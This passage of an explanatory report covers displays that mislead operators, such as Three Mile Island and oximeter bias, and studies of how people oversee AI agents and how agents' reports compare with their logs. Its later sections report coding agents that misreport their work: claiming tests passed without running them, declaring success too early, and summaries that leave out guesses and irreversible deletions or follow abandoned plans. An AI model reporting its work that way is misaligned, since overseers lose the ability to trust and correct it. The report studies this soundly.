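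Newer devices may do better. Philips (2026) announced a sensor with a root mean square error of 1.6%, and reported that accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between its groups with light and dark skin. This is the manufacturer's own claim. If the 0.5% refers to root mean square error, some bias is still possible. For example, a group's error could rise from 1.5% to 1.95% because its readings were about 1.2 points too high on average. The announcement doesn't give the average error for each group, which would show whether there was such a bias.

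In January 2025, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed new recommendations for testing pulse oximeters in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft that would not be binding even in its final form. The FDA wants manufacturers to test more people, assess their skin tone with both a colour scale and a measurement, and add a prominent statement to the label if a device performs comparably across skin tones. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* reports that the agency offered to review the evidence within 30 days for oximeters already on sale that need only the new label.

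The draft would replace recommendations from 2013, which many manufacturers seem to have ignored. Sleep Review describes an analysis of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendations. This measure is imperfect, because a manufacturer might have tested a varied group without mentioning it in the summary. The draft has not taken effect. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

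### Four ways a display departs from the system

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers identified in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site while operators saw normal readings. Because the attackers had falsified the display, operators needed evidence from outside the compromised system, such as the condition of the equipment.

| Failure | What the display followed | What people took it to show | Independent evidence |
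|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy taken for the state (Three Mile Island) | The command to the valve | The valve's position | Temperature of the pipe beyond the valve |
| A silent change of source (*Royal Majesty*) | An estimate from speed and heading | A satellite position | Loran-C, water depth, lights and buoys |
| Deliberate falsification (Stuxnet) | Values chosen by the attackers | The equipment's condition | The equipment itself |
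| An error that varies by group (oximeters) | Light absorbed by blood and affected by skin | Oxygen saturation, equally accurate for everyone | Arterial blood samples |

These failures need different remedies. When a display shows a proxy, the designer can measure the state directly, or at least label the lamp "open signal sent" so that nobody mistakes it for the valve's position. With that label, the operators at Three Mile Island still would not have known that the valve was open, but they would have had less reason to believe it was closed.

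Labeling a change of source is a weaker remedy, because the *Royal Majesty* had such a label and nobody noticed it. The NTSB wanted alarms that continue until someone turns them off, and autopilots that compare independent receivers. It also recommended *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers consider how each component might fail and trace the consequences. If the installers had asked what the officers would see when the antenna cable came off, they would probably have found that the main console would show no change.

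Deliberate falsification is harder to test for, since a display can pass every test and become false only when someone attacks it. Comparing readings may not help if the attacker controls all of them. An accidental fault, by contrast, often leaves inconsistencies, such as the absurd speeds on the *Royal Majesty*'s printout, because nobody is trying to hide it.

Of these failures, the oximeter's is the hardest for an attentive user to discover alone. A ship's officer could have detected the position error on a single voyage by checking Loran-C. A nurse who takes one arterial sample and finds the oximeter 4 points too high learns something important about that patient, but she cannot tell whether the error was due to chance or part of a pattern. To find a pattern, someone has to collect results from many patients and analyse them by group.

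### How often the same displays served well

The display failures at Three Mile Island and on the *Royal Majesty* are certain, but how often such failures occur is unknown. Before the Three Mile Island accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants from the same manufacturer. To estimate how often a lamp like the one at Three Mile Island misled operators, a researcher would also need to know how many times such valves had opened.

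In one of those cases, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, operators closed off the stuck valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. The case received much less attention than Three Mile Island, although it would have been useful to know what helped that crew find the fault.

The *Royal Majesty* had been in service for three years, and its officers had good reason to trust its GPS. Even a perfect record over those years, perhaps 150 weekly round trips, would not have ruled out a fault that occurs on 2% of voyages. The accident doesn't show that the fault was common, either. The accident report also can't show whether GPS made such voyages safer overall, because investigators don't study groundings that a display prevented.

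The oximeter studies are much better evidence than accident reports of how often a display is wrong, because they include readings that were right. In the Michigan hospital, the oximeter missed a saturation below 88% in 88 of the 749 readings for Black patients and did not in the other 661. A hospital can use such figures to compare oximeter models or decide when to order a blood test. But the figures do not include what any doctor saw, believed or did, whereas accident investigators can at least try to reconstruct this for the people involved.

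### What hindsight adds

Investigators know how the story ends, so they know which evidence mattered. The hot pipe at Three Mile Island looks like an obvious clue to anyone who already knows that the valve was open. Suppose instead that an operator thought the chance of a stuck valve was 1 in 1,000, that the pipe would read hot in 95% of such cases, and that it read hot half the time anyway because of the leak. The hot pipe should then have raised his estimate only to about 1 in 500. (The actual temperature was higher than the usual one, so it deserved more weight than this, but only from someone who compared the two.)

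A list of missed clues leaves out what people saw that night and rightly ignored. The *Royal Majesty*'s lookouts must have reported many lights over the years that meant nothing. This does not excuse the officer, who ignored several warnings in two hours and gave a false answer to a direct question. The NTSB made some allowance for hindsight. Fishermen who saw the ship out of place tried to radio it before the grounding, but the NTSB considered it reasonable that the officer did not respond, because the message lacked urgency and gave a position 17 miles from where he thought he was.

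Witnesses' testimony can also be unreliable. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found their positions about a mile apart. By then the ship had been drifting for some 28 hours and should have been about 14 miles off its track. Loran-C was correct at the grounding and showed no sign of having failed earlier, so his account is hard to believe. He may have been remembering a comparison from another day or protecting himself.

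Retellings leave out more of the detail. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, reduce the grounding to "complacency" lasting over 24 hours, and misname the ship the *Royal Majestic*. Complacency contributed, but their account omits the unread data marks and the alarm that compared two copies of the same estimate. Even a careful second analysis may add no new evidence. Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) reanalyzed the causes of the grounding with a formal method, but relied on the NTSB's report, so any factual mistake in it would have carried over into their analysis.

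## User studies of people overseeing AI agents

Researchers who study how people supervise AI agents can take a task that an agent has finished, establish whether the result is right, and then ask people to judge it. In two such studies, people missed roughly half of the errors, and their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed one.

### What a supervisor sees today

Most agents leave a *trace*, a record of their steps and the reasoning text they wrote. Software usually groups the steps under short summaries and puts the final answer at the end. An agent that uses a web browser also leaves screenshots, and its supervisor can often watch the browser live. An agent that writes code leaves changed files, which people commonly read as a *diff*, a view that marks added and deleted lines. Someone who runs several agents may have a dashboard with a panel for each one. Nearly all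 of this is analytic readout, and most of it is text.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard for viewing agent traces. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 factual questions about two finished traces, such as how an agent had divided its time or which files it had produced. They viewed one trace in AgentGUI and the other in an older dashboard. With AgentGUI they averaged 90 seconds a question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the older dashboard. One score of 50% with the older dashboard accounts for some of the difference in accuracy.

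The study had only eight participants, and the researchers told them where in each dashboard to look. The test measured only how well people could find facts in a trace. A supervisor may correctly answer that an agent spent 40 minutes training a model and still not know that the agent used the wrong data.

At 90 seconds a question, 14 or 15 questions take about 22 minutes, so a supervisor who examined every trace this closely could get through about 22 traces in an eight-hour day, or about 14 with the older dashboard. A company with a few hundred agents, each finishing several jobs a day, would need a large staff just to look up basic facts about what the agents had done.

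### Small errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, 12 people had the agent do three jobs at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the pizza order was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe list in 5 of 10, and the aquarium calculation in 10 of 12.

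Most of the errors were easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

The right answer was not always clear. Aquarium prices changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed disagreed about how to handle this, suggesting for example the average price or the weekend price. One of the three also saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was good enough. In Bennett and Flach's terms for displays, this is an intent-driven domain, and no designer could have drawn in advance the limit the agent should stay within.

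### Three shorter displays

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study added three shorter displays. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The *citation* display was a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The *specification* was a checklist of requirements a correct answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum membership would not bring guests.

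Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished jobs with each display. Two of the three jobs had produced wrong answers. Participants could say that an answer was right, that it was wrong, or that they had too little information to tell. For some jobs, the researchers accepted "too little information" as a correct response.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per job |
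|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display was tested on different jobs, so some of the differences may be due to how hard the jobs were. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and a flowchart of sensible steps looks much the same whether the agent carried them out well or badly. In the first study's tuna search, for example, the agent went to the right page but in most of the failed attempts did not scroll down to the appetizers.

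### Faster and more confident, with the same errors missed

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the matching text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished jobs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per job and could use a browser to check anything.

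Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. The effect size, Hedges' *g*, was 0.18. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, and 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. The 95% interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94, which is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain in accuracy.

The published percentages and average ratings are detailed enough to recover how many answers of each kind people got right.

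| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose with the new interface only because people accepted two more correct answers. They caught no more errors. A d′ calculated from these counts would rise from about 1.5 to about 2.1 (after the usual correction for a perfect score), so a couple of judgements can change d′ considerably in a small study.

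People caught errors about 40 seconds sooner, but the interval for this effect (*g* = −0.65) runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it could be chance. The evidence is slightly stronger that people became more confident about the errors they missed (*g* = 0.85), though the interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero.

The last two rows of the table are the most worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one. That difference could have helped catch errors, for instance by having a colleague recheck any answer for which confidence was rated below 4. With the new interface, people were about equally sure in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers. Each figure for wrong answers is based on only 11 judgements, so another study would have to confirm this.

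The green ticks may be part of the cause, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The researchers set the ticks by hand from the agent's trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met it. Automatic ticks would probably work the same way, but this meant that the ticks were not an independent check on the trace. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could verify particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search had been complete.

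Many participants used the browser to redo the job themselves, which would make the two interfaces look alike and may have hidden a real benefit or harm. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday use.

### Errors that pass every test

Errors are easier to define in programming, because a program either meets its requirements or does not. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it failed automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

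The study distinguishes three things people may mean when they say somebody oversaw an agent's work. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work, which the study measured by asking them. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to evaluate it, such as reading the code, running it or questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

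Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, excluding one with no usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Average confidence also stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

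Inactivity was seldom the problem. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory one.

| Where the attempt ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| General checks only, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
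| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to write code that totalled a customer's charges, and its version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal it, because the total would be $50 instead of zero. To think of that test, a person has to consider how the code might mishandle refunds in particular. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which left the agent to think of that possibility.

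Activity is a poor sign of oversight. People who fixed a defect spent longer on the task than people who missed it (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but they spent a larger share of that time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking. An employer who counted clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward people who miss defects. Eye movements and heart activity did not reliably show who would find the defect either.

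Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness, which averaged 4.14 for defects fixed and 3.49 for defects missed, were more informative than their confidence. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing different checks by the same person, because some people give high ratings whatever they do. A supervisor might therefore learn more from asking "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than "Am I sure?"

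After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. In the next three, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, while their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have helped, but participants had also had more practice, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

A visible failure seems to have sharpened people's attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the second group had only six people, but it fits the memory model that Lebiere and colleagues describe, in which a failure counts most just after it happens.

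The test was in some ways easier than real supervision. The tasks were short, and the agent's first version was wrong in four of the six, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. But the stakes were low, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. The definition of effective oversight also has problems. Four people who recognised a defect count as failures because they did not repair it, though sending the code back would have been adequate supervision. And since the measure counts only defects, a person who distrusted all the agent's code could do well on it. A fuller measure would include how often people spoiled or rejected correct code, as d′ does.

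### Keeping people near the agent

In these studies, people mostly judged work that the agent had already done. Supervisors can also catch mistakes while the agent is working, but many do not keep watching. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Nobody could tell whether an agent would take a few seconds or many minutes. Those who stayed to watch found the trace hard to follow, and those who left became absorbed in something else. One interviewee often failed to notice that an agent had finished, even while watching for it.

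Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a small panel beside the main conversation. A second language model reads the agent's trace as it appears, and the panel lists choices the agent made that the user never specified, along with ideas worth exploring. In an early version, whole cards appeared and disappeared, which drew people's attention, so the final version changes only small lines of text.

Sixteen employees of a technology company used agents to make short videos or simple web programs, once with Sidecar and once without. The median wait was a little over a minute in both conditions. People spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. They also felt less scattered and more involved in what the agent was doing with Sidecar. Six said the panel had helped them notice an unwanted decision while the agent was still working.

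Participants found working with the panel more mentally demanding, with the median rating rising from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. That increase might be acceptable to someone supervising one agent but not to someone supervising ten. Many participants also said that they paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code. Because a language model generates the panel, they may have relied on a short account that they did not check in place of a long one that they could not follow. The study did not measure whether the panel's lists were accurate or whether people's finished work was better.

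Sidecar is ambient in that people can ignore it, but it is still text. None of the four studies tested sound, vibration or an affective display for supervising agents. AgentGUI comes closest to a pictorial display, drawing each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office, with smaller figures for helpers the agent has started. Its test compared the whole dashboard with another dashboard, so it cannot show whether the office made a difference.

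The experiments with oximeters and soundscapes suggest that a tone could alert a person in another tab when an agent finishes, stops or starts waiting for an answer, since the software can detect these events reliably. Sound would be much less useful for revealing defects that raise no error. If a designer tied the sound to the automatic checks, defective code that passed them would sound the same as correct code, and a worker in the pixel-art office would look the same in both cases.

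### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight of agents will get worse, because the work weakens the abilities it requires. Their argument has three steps. First, an agent that keeps asking for permission teaches people to approve without reading, which they call approval fatigue. Second, people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 about automated plants. Third, developers may train later agents on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, this training will lead agents to produce more output of that kind, making them harder to supervise.

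The first step has reasonable support, but the others have less. Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from people's own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues infer the training loop from how developers use feedback, and present it only as a possibility. On the second step, the study of silent defects found that the share of defects fixed rose from 17% among beginner Python programmers to 57% among advanced ones, so a real loss of skill would probably matter. But people with more experience of AI agents did no worse than people with less. This is weak evidence against gradual decline, because the study covered 36 participants at a single point in time, and frequent users may have started out more skilled.

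Mitchell and colleagues answer the objections that people will adapt, that better tools will solve the problem, and that better-behaved agents will make oversight unnecessary. A stronger objection is that nobody needs to watch everything. A supervisor could check a random sample of finished work and rely on the agents to stop and ask about the rest when in doubt. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* points out that the rule for stopping has to balance the burden of an interruption against the risk of letting the agent continue. Gaube and colleagues also include a layer of oversight in which developers look for trends across many jobs rather than trying to correct each one.

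Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limiting which actions need approval and letting people review related changes together. They add measures to keep people attentive during the remaining reviews, such as breaks, regular practice without AI, and having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

Sampling gives an accurate defect rate, however, only if the reviewer recognises the defects in the sample. Suppose 10 of 100 sampled jobs contain a silent defect and the reviewer recognises 40% of them, about the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed theirs. The reviewer finds four and concludes that 4% of the work is defective, when the true figure is 10%. An organisation could correct this with one of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies, which is to plant known errors among the jobs and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors,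 the organisation can estimate that the sample contains about 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 real defects. But the planted errors have to be as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier and the reviewer catches 15 of the 20, the same calculation gives only about 5.

Escalation has a different weakness, because it works only if the agent recognises that something is doubtful. When Magentic-UI's agent estimated the price of a child's ticket, it usually carried on without asking. Too many questions are also a problem. If each agent stopped every 20 minutes and each question took two minutes to consider properly, ten agents would take up all of a supervisor's time, and with an eleventh the supervisor would have to answer some questions without proper thought. None of the four user studies varied the number of agents per supervisor, so they cannot show how quickly judgement declines as the number grows.

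Sampling and escalation work better together, but both can still miss rare errors. Suppose agents make 1,000 decisions, 20 of them harmful, and escalate 50 to a supervisor, including 15 of the harmful ones. Five harmful decisions remain among the other 950. If the supervisor samples 50 of those at random, the sample has about a 24% chance of containing at least one of the five. If he recognises 40% of the harmful decisions he sees, his chance of finding at least one falls to about 10%.

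Checking only a sample of decisions may be acceptable when errors are easy to undo, because a supervisor who samples every week will eventually learn roughly how often the agents fail and can change how he uses them. It is not enough when a single decision could delete a customer's records. For such actions, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* proposes a small, trusted piece of software outside the agent that blocks forbidden actions. A block on deleting records works even when nobody is watching, but it would not have stopped an agent from guessing the price of an aquarium ticket.

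## Comparing what AI agents report with what they did

An agent that guesses the price of an aquarium ticket may not mention the guess in its summary. To learn what happened, a supervisor can check three sources, which differ mainly in who or what produces them.

| Source | Produced by | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Software around the model, as each action happens | "Ran the test command at 14:02" | The agent's reasons, and sometimes whether the action worked |
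| Self-report | The agent, usually when it finishes | "All tests pass" | Anything the agent does not write down |
| Internal readout | Researchers' software, from the numbers inside the model | "Fake" near the top of a ranked list of words | Anything the method does not pick up |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats verifying an agent's work as checking its success, its important side effects and whether it followed the rules. An agent's own report gives no independent evidence of these, and an action log gives only some. A log entry for an upload may show only that the agent sent the command, much as the lamp at Three Mile Island showed only that a signal had been sent to the valve.

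### Three records of 5,851 coding sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' self-reports with their action logs in 5,851 sessions where developers used the agents on their own projects. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and about 83% used Claude Code. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file, editing it or running a command.

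The study treats the agent's last message in a session as its self-report. Many agents also state a plan as they work, which gives a third record besides the self-report and the action log. To make the records comparable, software sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types, including reading, writing and running commands.

On average, a self-report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a language model to reconstruct the log from the report alone, and they conclude that it recovered about a fifth of it.

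### The measures on a ten-action session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in some payment code. The agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. Its log shows ten actions:

1. Run the tests
2. Read the failing test
3. Read the payment code
4. Read the settings
5. Run the tests again
6. Read the error messages
7. Read the payment code again
8. Run a command that deletes a folder of saved data
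9. Edit the payment code
10. Edit the settings

The agent then reports, "I edited the payment code and ran the tests."

*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Each claim can match only one action, so the two claims here match two actions:

omission = 1 − 2/10 = 80%

*Recoverability* measures how well a reader could rebuild the log from the report. A reader who adds nothing would list one edit and one command. The study scores such a list with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong items and missing ones:

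F1 = 2 × correct items ÷ (items listed + actions in the log) = 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 10) ≈ 0.33

The F1 score is a third, even though the reader recovered only a fifth of the actions. F1 equals the share of actions recovered only when the list is as long as the log. The average F1 in the study was 0.20, so if the model's lists were much shorter than the logs, it typically recovered closer to a tenth of the actions than a fifth.

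*Repair* measures how much better the report fits the plan than the log. The report's order is edit, then command. Both steps appear in that order in the plan, so the fit is 2 out of 2. In the log, no command comes after an edit, so only one of the two steps can fit:

repair = 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5

The value is positive when the report is closer to the plan and negative when it is closer to the log. The order matters here because a developer would assume the tests ran on the edited code, but they ran only before the edit. Each claim is true by itself, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

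### Whether a short summary should mention everything

A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log and no easier to read. The sessions had a median of 59 actions and the reports a median of four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions cannot score below

1 − 4/59 ≈ 93% omission

The median omission rate was 94.9%, equivalent to matching three actions out of 59. This result therefore mostly reflects how short the reports were. The matching rule also exaggerates omission, because it counts "I updated all 12 test files" as one action when it refers to twelve edits.

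A session can also contain several requests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of five developer messages per Claude Code session in a larger set of sessions that includes SWE-chat. An agent may describe earlier work in earlier messages, but the omission rate is based on comparing only the last message with the log of the whole session. If the 59 actions came in five batches of about 12, four claims about the last batch could cover a third of it and still result in a 93% omission rate.

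Developers need to know about actions they would not expect, but seldom which files an agent read. In the payment example, "I deleted a folder of saved data and edited the settings" also has an omission score of 80%, but it includes the two actions that the developer is least likely to guess. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as those deleting whole folders. These made up 0.3% of all actions, so an agent could leave out every one and hardly change its omission score. The share of them that reports mention would be a more useful measure.

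Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report has to be shorter than a log. Their concern is that many people now judge an agent mainly by its report, which contains little evidence about how it worked. A very incomplete report is not much of a warning sign, either. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. (The paper's abstract states that omission did not depend on later correction, but this small difference was statistically significant.)

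### Reports that drift toward the plan

To study how reports treat abandoned plans, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured *divergence*, the share of planned steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order. The payment agent read and then edited the code but did not run the tests afterwards, so its divergence is 1/3. Divergence averaged 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions from which the software could extract a plan.

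Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from their plans.

An agent often plans before it has read the code, so changing the plan is not a fault in itself. Divergence did not predict whether a developer would later change the agent's work. But a report could hide a change of plan that the developer would have wanted to know about. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest this may happen because training favours coherent stories, or because agents use the plan as an outline when they summarise. They do not claim that agents do it intentionally.

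Part of the relationship follows from the definitions. If divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in the log in order, so any part of the report that fits the plan must fit the log too, and repair cannot be positive. More generally,

repair ≤ divergence × planned steps ÷ claims in the report

The medians in the study were six planned steps and four claims. With those numbers, repair can be at most 0.25 when one step is missing and 0.75 when three are. Repair is therefore likely to rise somewhat with the number of missing steps, even if agents ignore their plans when they write reports. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session and measuring the rise that remains.

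The sorting into types may also contribute. Software sorted tool calls by the tool and command, but it sorted plans and reports by their wording. A vague phrase such as "sort out the login problem" might get the same label in the plan and the report but match nothing in the log, which would raise both divergence and repair. This explanation is worth checking because a report with four claims should otherwise fit fairly easily into a log of 59 actions. A hand check found that 81% of the extracted plan steps were in the agents' text, but it did not cover the sorting.

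### The check that failed

The study also tried to measure how often agents made claims that their logs did not support. Simple rules checked claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the rest. By this method, 35.3% of claims had no support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
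|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. The model accepted 66 and the hand coder accepted 36, so they would have agreed on about 45 even if their judgements were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

κ = (55 − 45) ÷ (99 − 45) ≈ 0.19

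A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. In most disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the hand coder rejected, so a supervisor who used such a model to check agents' reports would trust those reports too much.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the 35.3%, so the study gives no rate of false claims. The hand coding doesn't provide one either. In it, 63 of the 99 claims were rejected, but the researchers sampled only claims that the rules could not settle, and they chose the sample to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all claims. An unsupported claim may also be true. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when its log contained only searches through the test files. The tests might have passed if somebody had run them, but the agent had no evidence for its claim.

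About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as whether a bug was fixed. Outcomes are often what a developer most wants to know, and claims about them are the hardest to check against a log, because a log of actions may not show their results.

### False reports that developers noticed

Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for breakdowns, which they defined as cases where the developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model found 16,118, and people who checked 200 of these judged 93% genuine. In 22.58% of the breakdowns, the agent had misreported its work, typically by claiming success too early. For example, an agent might report that an upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it had not.

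This percentage is a share of developers' objections, not of agents' reports. Suppose agents write 1,000 reports, 50 of them false. If developers notice 20 of the false reports and object to 60 other things, false reports make up 20 of 80 objections, or 25%. If the false reports are more convincing and developers notice only 5, the share falls to 5 of 65, or about 8%. Agents that deceived developers more successfully would look more honest by this measure. This is a realistic concern, since people in the user studies missed roughly half of agents' errors.

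Misreporting grew as a share of breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026, but breakdowns became less frequent, so misreporting may have become rarer too. Part of the growth in its share probably came from a shift toward command-line agents, for which misreporting made up 27% of breakdowns, compared with 20% for agents built into code editors. The increase within each group was not statistically significant.

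Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat, so their study covers some of the same work as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's. The two studies show that agents sometimes claim results they have not achieved, and that logs or developers can expose some of these claims. Measuring how often this happens would require checking a random sample of reports, including those that nobody had questioned.

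### Reading a model's internal activity

Reading an agent's internal states could in principle reveal something that appears in neither its reports nor its visible actions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe one method for doing this, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They applied it to Claude models made by Anthropic, which also published the work.

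A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers. The numbers after the last layer determine which token the model is likely to write next, while the numbers in the middle layers can hold intermediate results that never appear in the text.

The lens estimates which words the numbers in a middle layer incline the model to say, either immediately or later. To build it, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how small changes in the middle-layer numbers affect the last-layer numbers, and averaged the effects over 1,000 passages of text:

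J = average of (change in last-layer numbers ÷ change in middle-layer numbers)

Multiplying the middle-layer numbers at a given moment by J predicts their typical effect on the last layer. The model's final step then turns this prediction into a score for every token. Averaging over many passages helps separate a general readiness to output a word from how the model uses it in one passage.

Suppose that a middle layer held only two numbers. Raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score for "spider" on average and 0.5 to the score for "ant", while raising the second by 1 adds nothing to "spider" and 1 to "ant". If the numbers are now 3 and 1, the scores are

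spider = 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6

ant = 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5

The readout would list "spider" above "ant". A real model has far more numbers and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and the calculation includes some rescaling, but the principle is the same.

### Replacing the spider with an ant

A plausible word in a readout might have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing a model's internal activity. They gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced the part of the activity for "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

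They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the intended new answer in 70% of cases with two of the models and 54% with a smaller one. In another experiment, they asked a model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal representation of each item into a part that the lens could translate into words and a remainder. Swapping the first part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, although it made up about 93% of the representation.

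These tests are stronger evidence than a list of plausible words, because changing the activity changed the answer predictably. But even with the better models, the swap failed on 30% of the questions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some failures occur because the model represents a concept in a form that does not correspond to any single token.

### What written reasoning leaves out

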